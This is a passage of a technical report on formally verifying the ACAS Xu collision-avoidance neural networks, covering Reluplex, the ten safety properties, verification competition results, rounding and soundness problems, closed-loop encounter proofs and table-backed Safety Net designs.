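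A network with two units shows what the solver has to do. Let the input *x* run from 0 to 2, and let the output be

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

Suppose *y* must stay below 1.5. The question is then whether some *x* between 0 and 2 makes *y* at least 1.5.

The quickest method is to pass ranges through the network. The first unit outputs between 0 and 2. The second receives a number between −1 and 1, so it outputs between 0 and 1. The difference could therefore lie between −1 and 2, which does not rule out 1.5. This range is too wide because its upper end combines an output of 2 from the first unit, which requires *x* = 2, with an output of 0 from the second, which requires *x* to be at most 1.

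An exact analysis looks at what each unit does. The first never receives a negative number, so it simply outputs *x*. The second has two cases:

- If *x* is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* is at least 1, the second unit outputs *x* − 1, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The output never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

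Within each case every formula is linear, so the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear constraints, solves it quickly. But a network of this size can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. (This is Guy Katz, not the Katz who co-wrote the 2025 survey of collision-avoidance systems.) The paper's algorithm, also called Reluplex, extends simplex and delays splitting a unit into its two cases as long as possible.

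At first, Reluplex treats the input and output of a ReLU unit as separate variables and requires only that the output not be negative. In the example, the solver must find an *x* between 0 and 2 and a value of at least 0 for the second unit's output, *b*, such that *y* = *x* − *b* is at least 1.5. It might choose *x* = 1.5 and *b* = 0. These values satisfy the linear constraints but break the ReLU rule, because *x* − 1 is 0.5 and *b* should equal it. Correcting *b* lowers *y* to 1. Raising *x* to 2 brings *y* back up to 1.5, but then *b* should be 1, and correcting it lowers *y* to 1 again.

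After five such repairs to the same unit, the implementation splits it into its two cases. Here both cases contradict the requirement that *y* be at least 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT. Some queries need no split. If *y* instead had to be below 0.8, the solver could try *x* = 0.8 and *b* = 0. Since *x* − 1 is negative, *b* is already correct, and these values are a counterexample.

Reluplex also keeps tightening the range of each variable. If a unit's input range excludes negative values, the solver doesn't need to split that unit, as with the first unit in the example. In the ACAS Xu networks, once the solver had split about 10 per cent of the units, the ranges often removed the need to split any others. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight,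 taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that good advice should have. They checked four of them on most or all of the networks and the other six on one network each.

| | Situation | Required output | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
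| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict not the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict not the best advisory | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship | Clear of conflict not the best advisory | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Intruder very close, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
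| 6 | Intruder well away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Vertical separation lasts another 100 seconds | No strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | As in 7, with the intruder behind and weak left as the previous advisory | Clear of conflict or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
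| | **Total** | | **130** | **36** | **5** |

Proving property 4 took an average of five minutes per network, while proving property 6 took 50 hours on the only network checked.

A proof can cover a tiny region of a network's input range. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the ownship, with both aircraft near the top of their speed ranges. This region is about one forty-millionth of the input range, so a tester who drew a billion random inputs from the whole range would get only about 25 in the region.

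This proof has little practical value. The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the ownship's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The 42 networks give sensible advice in these situations, but it comes too late to help. Property 4 is more useful because the ownship is overtaking the intruder and still has three to nine seconds before they meet.

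Katz and colleagues left three networks out of their tests of property 3. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) included them and found that all three violate the property. These networks handle situations where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will remain vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. The aircraft will have passed each other long before then, so "clear of conflict" is the right advice. The violations show only that property 3 should not apply to these networks.

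The 2017 study also tested local robustness, the kind of property EASA has in mind when it describes formal methods as limited to local evaluations. It checked whether small disturbances to five arbitrary inputs could change the advisory from one network. For three of the inputs, it proved that no disturbance up to the largest size tested could change the advisory. The ten properties are broader, since they cover regions chosen for their meaning in flight instead of the surroundings of particular inputs. Global robustness, which requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs, was too hard to prove for the ACAS Xu networks. The proof has to consider two copies of the network at once, and Reluplex could manage this only for small networks.

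### Property 2, dangerous or badly chosen?

Property 2 produced 35 of the 36 violations. It applies when the intruder is more than ten miles away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second (about 36 knots), and the ownship is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more (about 680 knots). The property requires that the "clear of conflict" advisory not have the worst of the five scores. The other four advisories are all turns, so a network that violates the property outputs a turn advisory.

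Katz and colleagues report that this was "later determined to be acceptable behavior". The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, and the researchers tested property 2 only on networks for which that advisory was a turn. Continuing a turn for a while avoids advice that keeps switching on and off. A needless turn ten miles from another aircraft may disrupt traffic, but it does not by itself cause a near miss.

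The wording of the property is questionable too. At 1,145 feet per second, the ownship covers the distance in about 50 seconds. Collision-avoidance systems act in roughly the last minute before a potential collision, so a turn may well be reasonable if the slow aircraft is straight ahead and at a similar height, though it achieves nothing if that aircraft is behind.

A preference for the previous advisory explains why a network would rank weak left above clear of conflict, but not why it would also rank a strong right turn above it. The obvious check is to look up the same situations in the table. If the table also gives clear of conflict the worst score, the property is wrong; otherwise, the network has failed to reproduce the table. Katz and colleagues report such a comparison for property 8 but not for property 2. Property 2 was probably a poor choice, but an authority should be wary of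 an applicant who drops a requirement after the component fails it. The applicant would need a reason for dropping it that does not depend on the failure.

A solver stops at the first violation it finds, so Marzari and colleagues wanted to know how common violations were. They report that property 2 fails on 34 of the 45 networks, but they do not explain why this differs from the earlier count of 35 of 36. Running the disputed network on the earlier counterexample would resolve the discrepancy.

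The method estimates the violation rate, the share of inputs in the property's region that break the requirement. It repeatedly cuts the region in two so that each part contains about half of a sample of violations, and keeps one part at random. When the remaining part is small enough, a solver counts its violations exactly, and the method scales the count up to the whole region. Repeating this 350 times gives a lower limit on the violation rate that is correct with at least 99 per cent probability, and counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

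For the network that handles a previous advisory of weak left and 60 seconds until vertical separation is lost, the violation rate is between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent. Marzari and colleagues use the lower limit to calculate that there are at least 23,547 violating points, without listing them individually. This count assumes a grid of about a million points and would double if the grid had twice as many, so the percentage is more informative.

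At a violation rate of 2.35 per cent, a tester who draws random inputs from the region has a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation within about 130 tries. The tester only needs to write the requirement down and check the outputs against it. Reluplex took an average of 39 minutes per network to find a violation. The region makes up about one five-thousandth of the input range, so if the tester drew from the whole range, about 650,000 random inputs would probably be enough, and a computer can run a network this small that many times very quickly.

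The simulated encounters described earlier were much less likely to reveal the problem, because aircraft rarely meet at 680 and 36 knots. The simulations also counted near misses, alerts and reversals, so a needless turn at ten miles would have been counted as one more alert, when more than half of all encounters already produced one.

Reluplex found an input on which the network violated property 8 by disagreeing with the table. Katz and colleagues write that this confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. They considered the other kind of violation found in the 2017 study acceptable. The study's main contribution was its 130 proofs, which no amount of testing could have replaced.

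### From days to two minutes

Researchers have since turned the ten properties into a standard benchmark. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020, and its organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. The benchmark has 186 questions, 15 more than the original study, because it tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Solvers originally took from seconds to days to answer a question, and could not answer some at all. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

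Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 questions within that limit. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. The 186 questions include the five on which Reluplex had timed out.

Faster hardware accounts for some of this progress, since most of the tools now use graphics processors, but the methods have improved too. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex from the same research group, came second in 2023. The winner in both 2023 and 2026, α,β-CROWN, relies on linear bounds. For each unit, it keeps a formula that relates the unit's output to the network's inputs, instead of a range of numbers. In the two-unit example, ReLU(*x* − 1) is never less than *x* − 1, so *y* is never more than *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. This proves the property without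 separate cases. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem and calculates new bounds for many parts at once.

Two simpler entries solved many of the problems without such a tool. SuperSimple calculates linear bounds but never splits, and it completed 54 of the 139 proofs. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, trying evenly spread inputs and then searching around those with the most extreme outputs. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples, so a well-directed test program can find most violations in these networks. SobolBox also declared 115 properties true. The organisers penalised none of these answers, but its developer describes them as unsound because they rest on a search that found no counterexample.

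Vibecheck, one of the three tools with a perfect score, came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is an organiser of the competition, created it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. This suggests that writing a fast verifier no longer takes years of specialist work. The tool would still need qualification before an applicant could claim credit for its proofs.

### When rounding breaks a proof

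The proofs described so far treat the numbers in a network as real numbers, with unlimited precision. A computer normally uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and it rounds after almost every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. With real numbers, a unit that calculates (*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 outputs *x*, so an engineer can prove that the output is at least 1 whenever *x* is at least 1, but the 32-bit program outputs 0 for *x* = 1.

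Trained networks seldom contain such extreme weights, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But when two advisories have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the aircraft follows.

One remedy is to prove the property with a margin, as in the earlier example for EASA's objective IMP-06, on converting a trained model for the aircraft. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.001, two scores proved to differ by at least 0.003 cannot swap order. Xiang and Shao compare two versions of a network by joining them into one network whose output is the difference between their outputs, then calculating the range of that difference. This method accounts for altered weights, but not for rounding while the program runs.

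Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem because it can make the proof itself wrong. Reluplex may perform millions of steps on one question, and using exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues therefore used floating-point numbers, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated from the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. DO-333 gives credit only for sound methods, so an applicant could not have relied on the original 130 results without further evidence.

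Later tools have had similar trouble. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, report that Marabou gave unsound results on a set of image networks. The commercial optimiser it used could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected. PyRAT, another of the tools that answered all 186 questions in 2026, accounts for rounding, but its developers promise this only on an ordinary processor, not on a graphics processor.

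The competition discourages wrong answers by deducting 150 points for each one, while a correct answer earns 10. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and one that the organisers rejected. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none rejected, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The counts of rejected answers also include claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

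The organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, but rounding complicates the check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

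The organisers admit that the standard program also rounds, so a borderline case might give a different result on another computer. Certification concerns the computer on the aircraft, so engineers would have to run counterexamples there too.

A wrong proof is harder to detect. The penalty applies only if another tool finds a counterexample, so if every tool misses the counterexample, they all receive points for the same mistake. Two benchmarks address this. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find, and SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks.

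A more thorough solution is for the verifier to output its proof so that a separate program can check it. For the two-unit network, the proof would list the two cases and the constraints that conflict in each. For example, when *x* is at most 1 and *b* is at least 0, *x* − *b* is at most 1, which conflicts with the constraint that it be at least 1.5. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, and this is little enough work that it can use exact fractions. An applicant could then use a fast, complicated or AI-written verifier and concentrate on qualifying the much simpler checker.

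Katz and colleagues named such proofs as a goal in 2017. Several groups have since developed verifiers that produce them, but requiring them in the competition is still a longer-term aim, according to Ladner and colleagues. Even a checked proof about real numbers needs a margin for rounding error before it applies to the program on the aircraft.

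## Proofs about whole encounters between two aircraft

A network can satisfy properties like the ones Reluplex proved and still let two aircraft collide, because each property concerns a single advisory. Suppose engineers prove that a network always advises a strong turn when an intruder is ahead and less than 20 seconds away. The network could satisfy this property by alternating between strong left and strong right every second. An ownship flying at 200 feet per second would end up about 1,900 feet to one side of its original path if it turned steadily for those 20 seconds. The alternating turns would move it only about 100 feet, which may not keep it outside the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

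A closed-loop property covers the whole encounter. The network gives an advisory, the aircraft fly on for a second, and their new positions become the next inputs. In the ACAS Xu prototype, each advisory also selects which of the 45 networks runs next. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, regard this switching as the greatest challenge. If an analysis can't rule out either of two advisories, it has to follow both, each through a different network. The researchers proved ten selected encounters safe, each with a little uncertainty about the ownship's starting position. In a tail chase, one of their tools kept splitting its sets of positions until it ran out of memory, so they allowed uncertainty in only one direction.

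### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that no encounter that starts outside the system's range of 60,760 feet ends in an NMAC, which they call a collision. They assumed that the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

Their method rounds the state of the encounter to a grid before the network sees it. At first the grid had steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The network then gives the same advisory everywhere in a grid cell, so running it once settles that cell. Nobody has to analyse its ReLU units, and the method works for any size or type of network. It has five steps:

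1. Bak and Tran list every form a collision can take at the moment it happens. Only relative positions matter, so they put the intruder at the centre of the map, flying due east. Four squares of 500 feet cover the circle around it where the ownship must be. There are 11 bands for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the ownship's heading, five possible last advisories, and two cases for altitude (level or changing). Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 cells.
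2. For each cell, they run the aircraft backwards for one second. If the last advisory was strong right, the ownship was heading 3 degrees further left a second earlier. An intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second was 1,100 feet further west.
3. They run the network on the grid cells in this earlier region and keep those where it gives the required advisory, in this case strong right. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so they try all five.
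4. They repeat the second and third steps on whatever remains. If nothing remains, no encounter can lead to the collision cell. If a remaining part lies beyond 60,760 feet, they have a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
5. They take a starting point from that path and fly the encounter forwards with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the failure is real. Otherwise they make the grid finer and try again.

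Starting from the collisions keeps the search small, since most pairs of aircraft 60,760 feet apart never come near each other. The search also can't miss a collision of the rounded system. Any such collision ends in one of the cells, and the third step keeps the aircraft's positions from a second earlier because the network gave that advisory there. The same argument applies to each earlier second, back to the start.

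A proof obtained this way applies to the system with rounding. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that this system is only a surrogate for the real one. But a manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft, and the proof would then apply to the system in use. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification because the rounded system behaves like a large lookup table, though they expect it to give slightly worse advice.

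The analysis is also limited because it checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot circle between checks. The proof covers every starting distance, so it would probably catch a nearly identical encounter that began a fraction of a second later. This is a good reason to think the gap is small, but an applicant would have to close it.

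### Collisions within a minute

Bak and Tran usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The aircraft also collided under the original networks. Bak and Tran published four encounters in detail. The last column below shows how close the aircraft would have come if neither had turned, calculated from the published starting positions and speeds.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | Separation without any turn |
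|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | about 490 ft |
| Turn into the intruder's path | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | about 4,300 ft |
| Fast ownship, changing altitude | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | more than 10 miles |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 | about 75 ft |

In the first encounter, the network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, or an extra advisory that tells the ownship not to turn.

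The second encounter is more worrying because the aircraft would have passed at a safe distance if the system had been switched off. The intruder approaches from behind on a path that the ownship has already cleared. After seven seconds the network commands a right turn, and it keeps the ownship turning for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Bak and Tran point out that a system can have a good risk ratio and still cause such collisions.

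The system also caused the third collision. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds, still separated vertically, and would have been more than ten miles apart by the time they reached the same height. Instead, the network turned the ownship to the right for over a minute. This brought the aircraft within 498.5 feet of each other, which only just counts as an NMAC.

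The fourth encounter reveals a probable design fault. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the situation has hardly changed. In this encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right at that moment, and a collision followed.

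The speeds affect how much these failures matter. An intruder at 1,100 feet per second flies at about 650 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. The fourth encounter, at about 66 and 231 knots, could easily involve a small uncrewed aircraft and a turboprop. The networks may also have inherited some of these faults from the original table. Bak and Tran don't report replaying the encounters with that table, which would show whether the compression or the policy itself caused the failures.

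Most of the early collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. They refined the grid to 250 feet and 50 feet per second and proved that the rounded system is safe if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and further refinement produced the third encounter in the table. The proved range starts at about 590 knots, which few uncrewed aircraft can reach, so the proof has little bearing on the system's main use.

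### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran then tested whether simulation would have found the same failures. They ran 100 batches of random encounters in level flight and 100 with changing altitude. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, as in the first evaluation of the compressed table, but now the sensors were perfect and the intruder flew straight, as in the proofs. The starting values were spread evenly over the whole operating range.

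| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Average runs per collision | 88,000 | 21 million |
| Chance that a batch shows no collision | practically zero | 93% |
| Runs for a 95% chance of at least one | 260,000 | 64 million |

The last three rows follow from the first. If collisions occur independently at an average of 0.07 per batch, the chance of none in a batch is e^−0.07, or 93 per cent. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of at least one collision requires three times the average number of runs per collision, or about 64 million. This estimate comes from only seven collisions in 150 million runs, so the true requirement could plausibly be between 30 and 160 million.

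When altitude changes, a random run leads to a collision only if it also starts with the right time until vertical separation is lost, so collisions are much rarer. A tester who ran one batch of 1.5 million simulations would most likely see no collisions, even though the system is unsafe. In level flight, simulation easily found collisions, which showed without formal methods that these networks can let aircraft collide even with perfect sensors.

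The collisions found in level flight mostly involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. (The paper's prose has the two aircraft the wrong way round.) The random runs missed collisions at more extreme speeds:

| Fastest ownship in a collision (ft/s) | 150 million random runs | Backward analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 452 | 882 |
| Changing altitude | 343 | 964 |

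Bak and Tran similarly compare the slowest intruders in level flight, which flew at 928 feet per second in the random runs and 390 in the backward analysis. The figure of 928 must be wrong, because the intruders' speeds could not have the reported standard deviation of 147.5 if they all lay between 928 and 1,200 and averaged 998.

The comparison somewhat favoured the backward analysis, which Bak and Tran directed at fast ownships, while the random runs had no guidance. A search program that moved towards the closest encounters might have done much better than the random runs, as SobolBox did on the open-loop properties, but it still could not have proved that any range of speeds was safe.

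The collision rates also do not predict the risk in service, because real aircraft do not fly at evenly spread speeds and angles. Still, the networks performed well on average. About one in 400 of the random pairs would come within 500 feet if neither aircraft turned, by simple geometry. Only one in 88,000 level-flight runs ended in a collision, so the networks removed more than 99 per cent of the risk under these ideal conditions.

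### Following every encounter forwards

The more common approach starts with all possible encounters and follows them forwards. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied it to two simpler open-source systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. They divided the situations into cells and used a network verifier, ReluVal, to find every advisory a network might give in each cell. They then assumed that any of those advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, calculated where the aircraft might be a second later, and marked every cell that overlapped this region. They repeated this until the marked cells stopped changing.

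If no marked cell contains a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the system is safe for all time. If one does, the alarm may be false, as in abstract interpretation. Forward analysis can therefore prove properties of the original network without rounding, but it is poor at finding real collisions.

For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. With exact turns and an intruder that flies straight, they proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart once they are at the same height. Bak and Tran later analysed the ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds:

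| | Forward, HorizontalCAS | Backward, ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each network | 5 layers of 25 units | 6 layers of 50 units |
| Cells | 74.1 million, covering all situations | 38,400, covering collisions only |
| Computing time | 227 processor-hours | 60.6 seconds on the 128-processor server |
| System proved safe | Original networks | Networks with rounded inputs |

The backward analysis used larger networks and took at most about two processor-hours, assuming all 128 processors were busy throughout. That is a hundredth of the time the forward analysis took. But the two proofs cover different things, because only the backward one needs a rounding layer on the aircraft.

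In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) used forward analysis on the five actual ACAS Xu networks for level flight. They fixed both speeds and placed the intruder on a circle around the ownship. They divided its possible positions and headings into 198,764 cells and split any cell they could not prove safe. After 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. The figure was about 75 per cent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and between 85 and 100 per cent for those from other directions.

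The other 9.7 per cent may still be safe. The circle's radius was only about 8,000 feet, and the analysis assumed that the system had not yet ordered a turn. In service, it would often have ordered one much earlier, so some of these states may never occur. Clavière and colleagues suggest using the results to build a monitor that hands control to a more robust system whenever an encounter starts in an unproved state.

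### Open-loop proofs that do rule out a collision

Teuber and colleagues chose a better open-loop property, so they did not have to follow the aircraft through each encounter. They began with a theorem from Jeannin and colleagues' proofs about climbs and descents. The theorem supplies a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted advisories in each situation. An aircraft that follows a permitted advisory always ends up in a situation that the envelope also covers. So if a network gives only permitted advisories in every covered situation, the same reasoning applies to every later second, and the proof has no time limit.

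This reduces the closed-loop problem to one question about a single output. However, the envelope's boundaries are curved, and standard network verifiers accept only straight ones. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, approximates the curves with straight lines, passes the resulting questions to a verifier, and checks each counterexample against the exact curves. They used it on networks for climbs and descents, each with 270 ReLU units, and assumed that the intruder flies level.

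| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with a forbidden advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | 0 |
| The six advisories to climb or descend | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

The tool lists every region where a network gives a forbidden advisory, and engineers could use the list to retrain the network or decide when a backup should take over. A forbidden advisory does not always lead to an NMAC, because a later advisory may correct it. But in one encounter, the network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, and an NMAC followed six seconds later. Even the two networks with safe results had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

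Julian and Kochenderfer had proved their own VerticalCAS networks safe against intruders in level flight. Their result does not conflict with that of Teuber and colleagues, because their networks were smaller and their encounters started either 40 seconds before the aircraft met or at the edge of the altitude range. Teuber and colleagues also included situations with as little as six seconds left, some of which a well-behaved system might never reach.

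Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, judged the full problem for the unrounded ACAS Xu networks to be "currently out of reach of verification tools". Known collisions already rule out a proof that every encounter is safe, so the remaining task is to map which encounters are. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly competition for closed-loop tools, which had four tools and 12 problems. Its VerticalCAS problem has nine small networks and an intruder that does not manoeuvre. One of the tools, CORA, usually runs random simulations first and attempts a proof only if none of them breaks the requirement.

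### Turning intruders, slow pilots and noisy sensors

If aircraft collide in an analysis that assumes perfect sensors and instant responses, the collision is stronger evidence of a flaw in the system, because neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot can have caused it. The original simulations could not separate these causes. The same assumptions weaken a proof of safety, because it then covers only the easiest conditions.

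Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed several assumptions to see when their proofs would fail:

| Departure from the ideal | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship's vertical acceleration differs by up to 5 ft/s² | VerticalCAS | Proved safe |
| The same, by up to 6 ft/s² | VerticalCAS | No proof |
| Pilot responds up to 3 seconds late | VerticalCAS | Proved safe only with repeated reversals blocked |
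| Turn rates of both aircraft differ slightly | HorizontalCAS | No proof |
| The same, by up to 0.2 degrees per second | HorizontalCAS, retrained | Proved safe |
| Position error of up to 5% of the distance | HorizontalCAS | No proof |
| Both aircraft equally fast | HorizontalCAS | No proof |

The result for pilot delay shows how individually sensible advisories can combine badly. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent. If the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, the aircraft rises above the intruder, so the network reverses and advises a climb. With a three-second delay, the pilot may always be obeying an outdated advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that keeps the previous advisory whenever the network would reverse a second time, and the proof then succeeded.

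Sensor error led to the same kind of repeated reversal in HorizontalCAS, and it made the network analysis take about a hundred times as long. Julian and Kochenderfer expected that a similar rule, or a higher penalty for reversals in training, would fix the reversals. Retraining had already helped with inexact turns, though it also led to more alerts. Even failed proofs were useful to designers because they showed which behaviour to change.

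The assumption that the intruder flies straight may matter most. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random encounters with the ACAS Xu networks in level flight for each of five intruder behaviours. With a straight-flying intruder, 0.0008 per cent ended in a collision, or about eight encounters, which roughly agrees with Bak and Tran's rate. With an intruder that turned constantly, the rate rose to between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent, at least 50 times as high. (One caption describes the figures as collisions per million runs, but a million runs cannot produce 0.0008 of a collision, so the percentages in the column headings must be right.)

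No network can be safe against every possible intruder, because a faster one that steers towards the ownship can always catch it. The tables behind these networks therefore give sharp manoeuvres a low probability. A formal analysis has to count every possible collision, however unlikely, so engineers must exclude some manoeuvres completely before they can prove that the network is safe. The proof for the retrained HorizontalCAS allows the intruder to turn at up to 0.2 degrees per second, while the underlying table allows for 1 degree per second. To judge how useful such a proof is in service, an authority would need traffic data on how often real aircraft turn faster than the proof allows.

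## Safety Nets: a neural network corrected by a stored table

Engineers who find a fault in a collision-avoidance network can retrain it, but the new network may have faults of its own. A Safety Net is a design that works around the faults instead. Engineers compare the network with the original table over its whole range and save the table's advisory wherever they cannot show that the two agree. In flight, the system gives the saved advisory if there is one for the current situation. Otherwise it runs the network.

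All the safety in this design comes from the table, and a better network only reduces how much of the table must be stored. A network that was wrong everywhere would still be acceptable, but the whole table would have to be stored, so the design would save no memory.

Suppose a table gives the right answer, zero, for each whole number from 0 to 10. One way to compare the three-unit network that has a false alarm near 6 with this table is to try to prove that the network outputs zero throughout each of the ten intervals between neighbouring entries. The proof succeeds for nine intervals but fails for the one from 6 to 7, so that interval goes into the store, and an input of 6.1 gets the table's zero.

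The engineer could instead run the network on the eleven whole numbers. The network gets all of them right, so the store stays empty. This is safe only if the aircraft rounds every input to a whole number before the network receives it, so that 6.1 becomes 6. Without the rounding, the false alarm comes back.

### Proving agreement box by box

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) uses proofs over intervals for the turn advisories of ACAS Xu. It covers only aircraft at the same height, with the ownship flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. The three remaining inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading. The table's grid divides these situations into 304,000 boxes, each with a table entry at every corner.

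A network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there is one that the table gives at some corner. In 87 per cent of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that one. In the rest, the network may give any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box, even if one is a strong left turn and another is a strong right turn.

DeepPoly, a fast abstract interpretation tool that can leave some questions undecided, took about 15 minutes to go through the boxes. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network, to check the boxes it left undecided. Most of the boxes that were slow to check were in situations where the system orders a turn.

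Christensen and colleagues summarise the results for the two best designs. The network with layers of equal width gave the same advice as the table in 95.4 per cent of cases. It took up 122 MB, and its store took up 162 kB. The network with layers that narrow towards the output agreed with the table in 95.8 per cent of cases. It took up 218 MB, and its store took up 39 kB.

The figure of 122 MB for the networks is hard to explain. A network with six layers of 50 units needs 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 of them, but the original prototype has 45. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023), a presentation by one of the study's co-authors, gives 3 MB for the prototype's networks. The 122 MB may cover many more networks than the prototype has, or it may be a mistake.

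The stored tables are small partly because the aircraft speeds were fixed. Damour and colleagues argued that these speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advice. This argument only weakly supports a safety claim, because most of the collisions Bak and Tran found in level flight involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

The table has 11 bands for each speed, so letting both speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. According to Pagetti, the quickest analysis took three days and proved agreement in 92.9 per cent of the boxes, leaving 2.6 million unproved. The developers had trained the network in that analysis with a method that limits how sharply its output can change, which makes proofs easier. For one of the prototype's own networks, the analysis would have taken more than a year. If the store records each unproved box by two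 opposite corners, as in the 2021 study, it needs 40 bytes per box, or about 100 MB.

### The table as the requirement

Damour and colleagues argued for certification by treating the table as the requirement. Authorities already recognise the standard that defines the table. If engineers show that the network and its store together always agree with the table, they have verified the component against a complete specification. By contrast, the ten properties in the Reluplex study had no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard, and Damour and colleagues thought them insufficient for certification.

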